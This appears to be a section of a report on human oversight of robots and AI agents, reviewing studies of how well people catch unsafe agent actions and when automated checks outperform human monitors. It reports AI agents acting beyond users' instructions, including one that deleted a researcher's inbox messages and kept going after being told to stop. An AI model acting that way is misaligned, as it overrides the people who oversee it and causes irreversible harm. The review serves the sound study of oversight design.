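Governments increasingly require a person to review software's decisions. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that require or recommend such reviews, such as a judge reviewing a computer's estimate of whether a defendant will reoffend. He argues that these policies have two flaws.

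People mostly can't do what policies on human oversight ask of them. When they override an algorithm, they often make the result worse. Explanations of how an algorithm reached its answer can make them trust wrong answers more. Police in London who checked a facial recognition system's matches judged them correct at three times the actual rate.

The other flaw is that a human reviewer makes a bad system look safe and gives the agency's leaders someone to blame when it fails. They can still praise the algorithm when things go well. Green cites Elish, whose "moral crumple zone" is the same idea.

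Green argues that before an agency uses an algorithm for an important decision, it should have to justify that use in writing and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the use. An employer could apply the same principle to robots by testing whether a cleaner can prevent collisions before counting the cleaner as a safeguard.

His pessimism applies only partly to robots. A judge has no quick way to check a risk score, but a cleaner who sees water on the floor knows something is wrong.

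Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, ask what an overseer would need in order to reduce risk. Their answer is an analysis by researchers in law, psychology, philosophy and computer science, not an experiment. It has four parts:

- *Causal power* means that the person can change what the system does or the effects it has. A factory robot might need a stop button, for example.
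- *Epistemic access* means that the person knows enough about the situation to see the risk and choose a remedy.
- *Self-control* means that the person can decide and follow through. Someone whose job is so dull that any normal mind would wander lacks it.
- *Fitting intentions* means that the person wants to reduce the risk, and has no competing interest that gets in the way.

Sterz and colleagues argue that overseers are morally responsible when they have enough power over the system and its effects, suitable access to information about the situation, and control over their own actions. If they are right, an employer that withholds information or power from an overseer can't fairly blame that person when something goes wrong.

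Most of the seven conditions for robots fit this scheme, but the power to stop without penalty fits it awkwardly. Sterz and colleagues count a stop button that doesn't work as a "pseudo-option", but an unattractive option is still a real one. A picker who will be disciplined for stopping a robot therefore still has causal power in their sense. The penalty instead distorts the picker's intentions, much as they say a hiring manager is in conflict when asked both to find the best candidates and to check the software for unfairness. An employer could meet the requirement for causal power by installing a working stop button, even if nobody would press it.

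They also note that accountability can backfire. If overseers have to file a report whenever they override a system, some will let a doubtful output pass to avoid the report.

Having a choice may also affect how people see their own part in an outcome. In the experiment described in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a drone crash than those who had one. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers should find the work meaningful and be able to master it, based on workshops and research on job design. The recycling sorters already had much of this, but they lacked recognition from the company's executives.

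### Experiments with AI agents

AI agents that send emails, edit files or run commands often ask a person to approve each action. Researchers have measured how often people approve actions they should refuse, but nobody has measured this for workers beside robots.

In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each received 12 requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one example, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the full invoice data.

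| What the participant saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. Stating the consequence may have helped further, but the difference from the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best display, people approved about one in four unsafe requests.

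Rules written in advance can protect people less than they expect. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who reviewed each action individually let through about 40 percent of these. Another group first set rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, and let through about 60 percent.

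The rules failed because people put off decisions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then usually approved the action when the agent asked. Rules for working near robots can have the same weakness if they leave decisions to a worker in a hurry, as "use your judgment near the robot" does. A specific rule, such as "press the emergency stop before reaching under the forks", makes the decision in advance.

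Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger test, with 1,053 paid testers of the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6 percent of these commands, while an automated check blocked 89 percent. They caught about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual.

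Adding a person to the automated check would hardly have helped. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the check missed, so together they would have caught 89.6 percent, compared with 89.0 percent for the check alone.

In ordinary use, people approve 97 percent of the agent's individual requests but reject 39 percent of the plans it proposes. They may reject a plan because they dislike it rather than because it is dangerous, so the figures don't show that people are better at catching errors in plans. But they probably read plans more carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft, for similar reasons, wants people to review only uncertain or high-impact actions.

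People supervise better when failures are visible. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people supervised a coding agent that sometimes made mistakes. They readily identified faulty code that failed the checks, but they often missed hidden defects in code that passed and remained highly confident. Many ran general checks that could not have revealed these defects. A new display described in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) helped people find errors faster and feel more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

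An employer therefore can't find out whether an oversight role works by asking the overseer. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if a person's approvals are a formality, the system is in practice more autonomous than the policy specifies. It suggests measuring how long people take to approve, how often they reject or change something, and how quickly they take competent control after a handover. An airport could easily measure the speed of handovers, since its robots already report their own faults.

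Employers can also plant harmless errors and count how many the overseer catches, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends. A short test gives limited reassurance, because a worker who catches all 20 planted errors could still have a true miss rate as high as 14 percent.

### Where the comparison with software fails

The cleaner and the person approving an agent's emails both oversee a machine, but their situations differ in ways that affect the design.

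Workers beside a robot can be hurt by it, which gives them a strong reason to pay attention but also makes every intervention risky. An office worker who approves a harmful email is usually safe, and the harm falls on the customer whose data is leaked. Lockout and safe distances protect the floor worker but have no counterpart in the office, where employers should worry more about boredom and haste.

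Many robot failures are also easy to see, such as a stalled machine, a puddle or a heap of missed plastic. The file of invoice data, by contrast, looked ordinary, and what made it dangerous had happened several steps earlier. Some robot faults, such as the worn gate lock in Michigan, are hidden in the same way. For those, the software experiments are a better guide than the airport fieldwork.

A robot usually has an emergency stop that works at once and does no further harm, although a machine that must balance may fall over. But software can act before anyone thinks to stop it, and nobody can recall a sent message. Yan mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and continued when she told it to stop. The stop therefore has to work outside the agent, for example by cutting off its access to the mailbox.

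Software has a clear advantage over robots because its requests can wait. The volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study took about half a minute with the more detailed displays, while a robot arm can reach a person in less than a second. An office overseer has time to think about each decision if there aren't too many. Employers can also test the overseer with fake requests at no risk, whereas a planted fault in a moving robot could hurt someone.

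### Should some systems have no human monitor?

For some hazards, a human monitor is useless or even increases the danger. Nobody can react in time to an arm that is already moving towards them, so a scanner or a fence has to provide the protection. An employer that lists a watchful worker as the safeguard may decide it doesn't need the scanner. If the worker has to stand near the robot to watch it, the role also puts one more person in danger.

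Green accepts a version of this argument for government decisions. He thinks software should make a decision mostly or entirely alone when the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. Anthropic's test supports this view for routine commands, since people added almost nothing to the automated check.

There are two good replies to the argument for removing the human monitor. First, automatic checks mainly catch what their designers expected, while workers can notice other problems, such as a bottle that falls where no robot's camera detects it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to working systems themselves. Second, jams and other exceptions will still happen without a monitor, and whoever clears them needs training, time and a lock to keep the machine off.

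The objection is therefore strongest against relying on workers to watch robots, and much weaker against having them stop and repair robots. An employer can reasonably decide that nobody has to watch a reliable robot for a whole shift, but everyone nearby should still be able to stop it, and a named person should still be responsible for getting it working again.

A machine that needs constant watching may be unfit for the place where it runs. Green similarly argues that an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that people would often have to override. Keeping the airport's robots off the floor while the terminal was busy would have prevented most of the near misses the cleaners described, without asking the cleaners to watch the robots.
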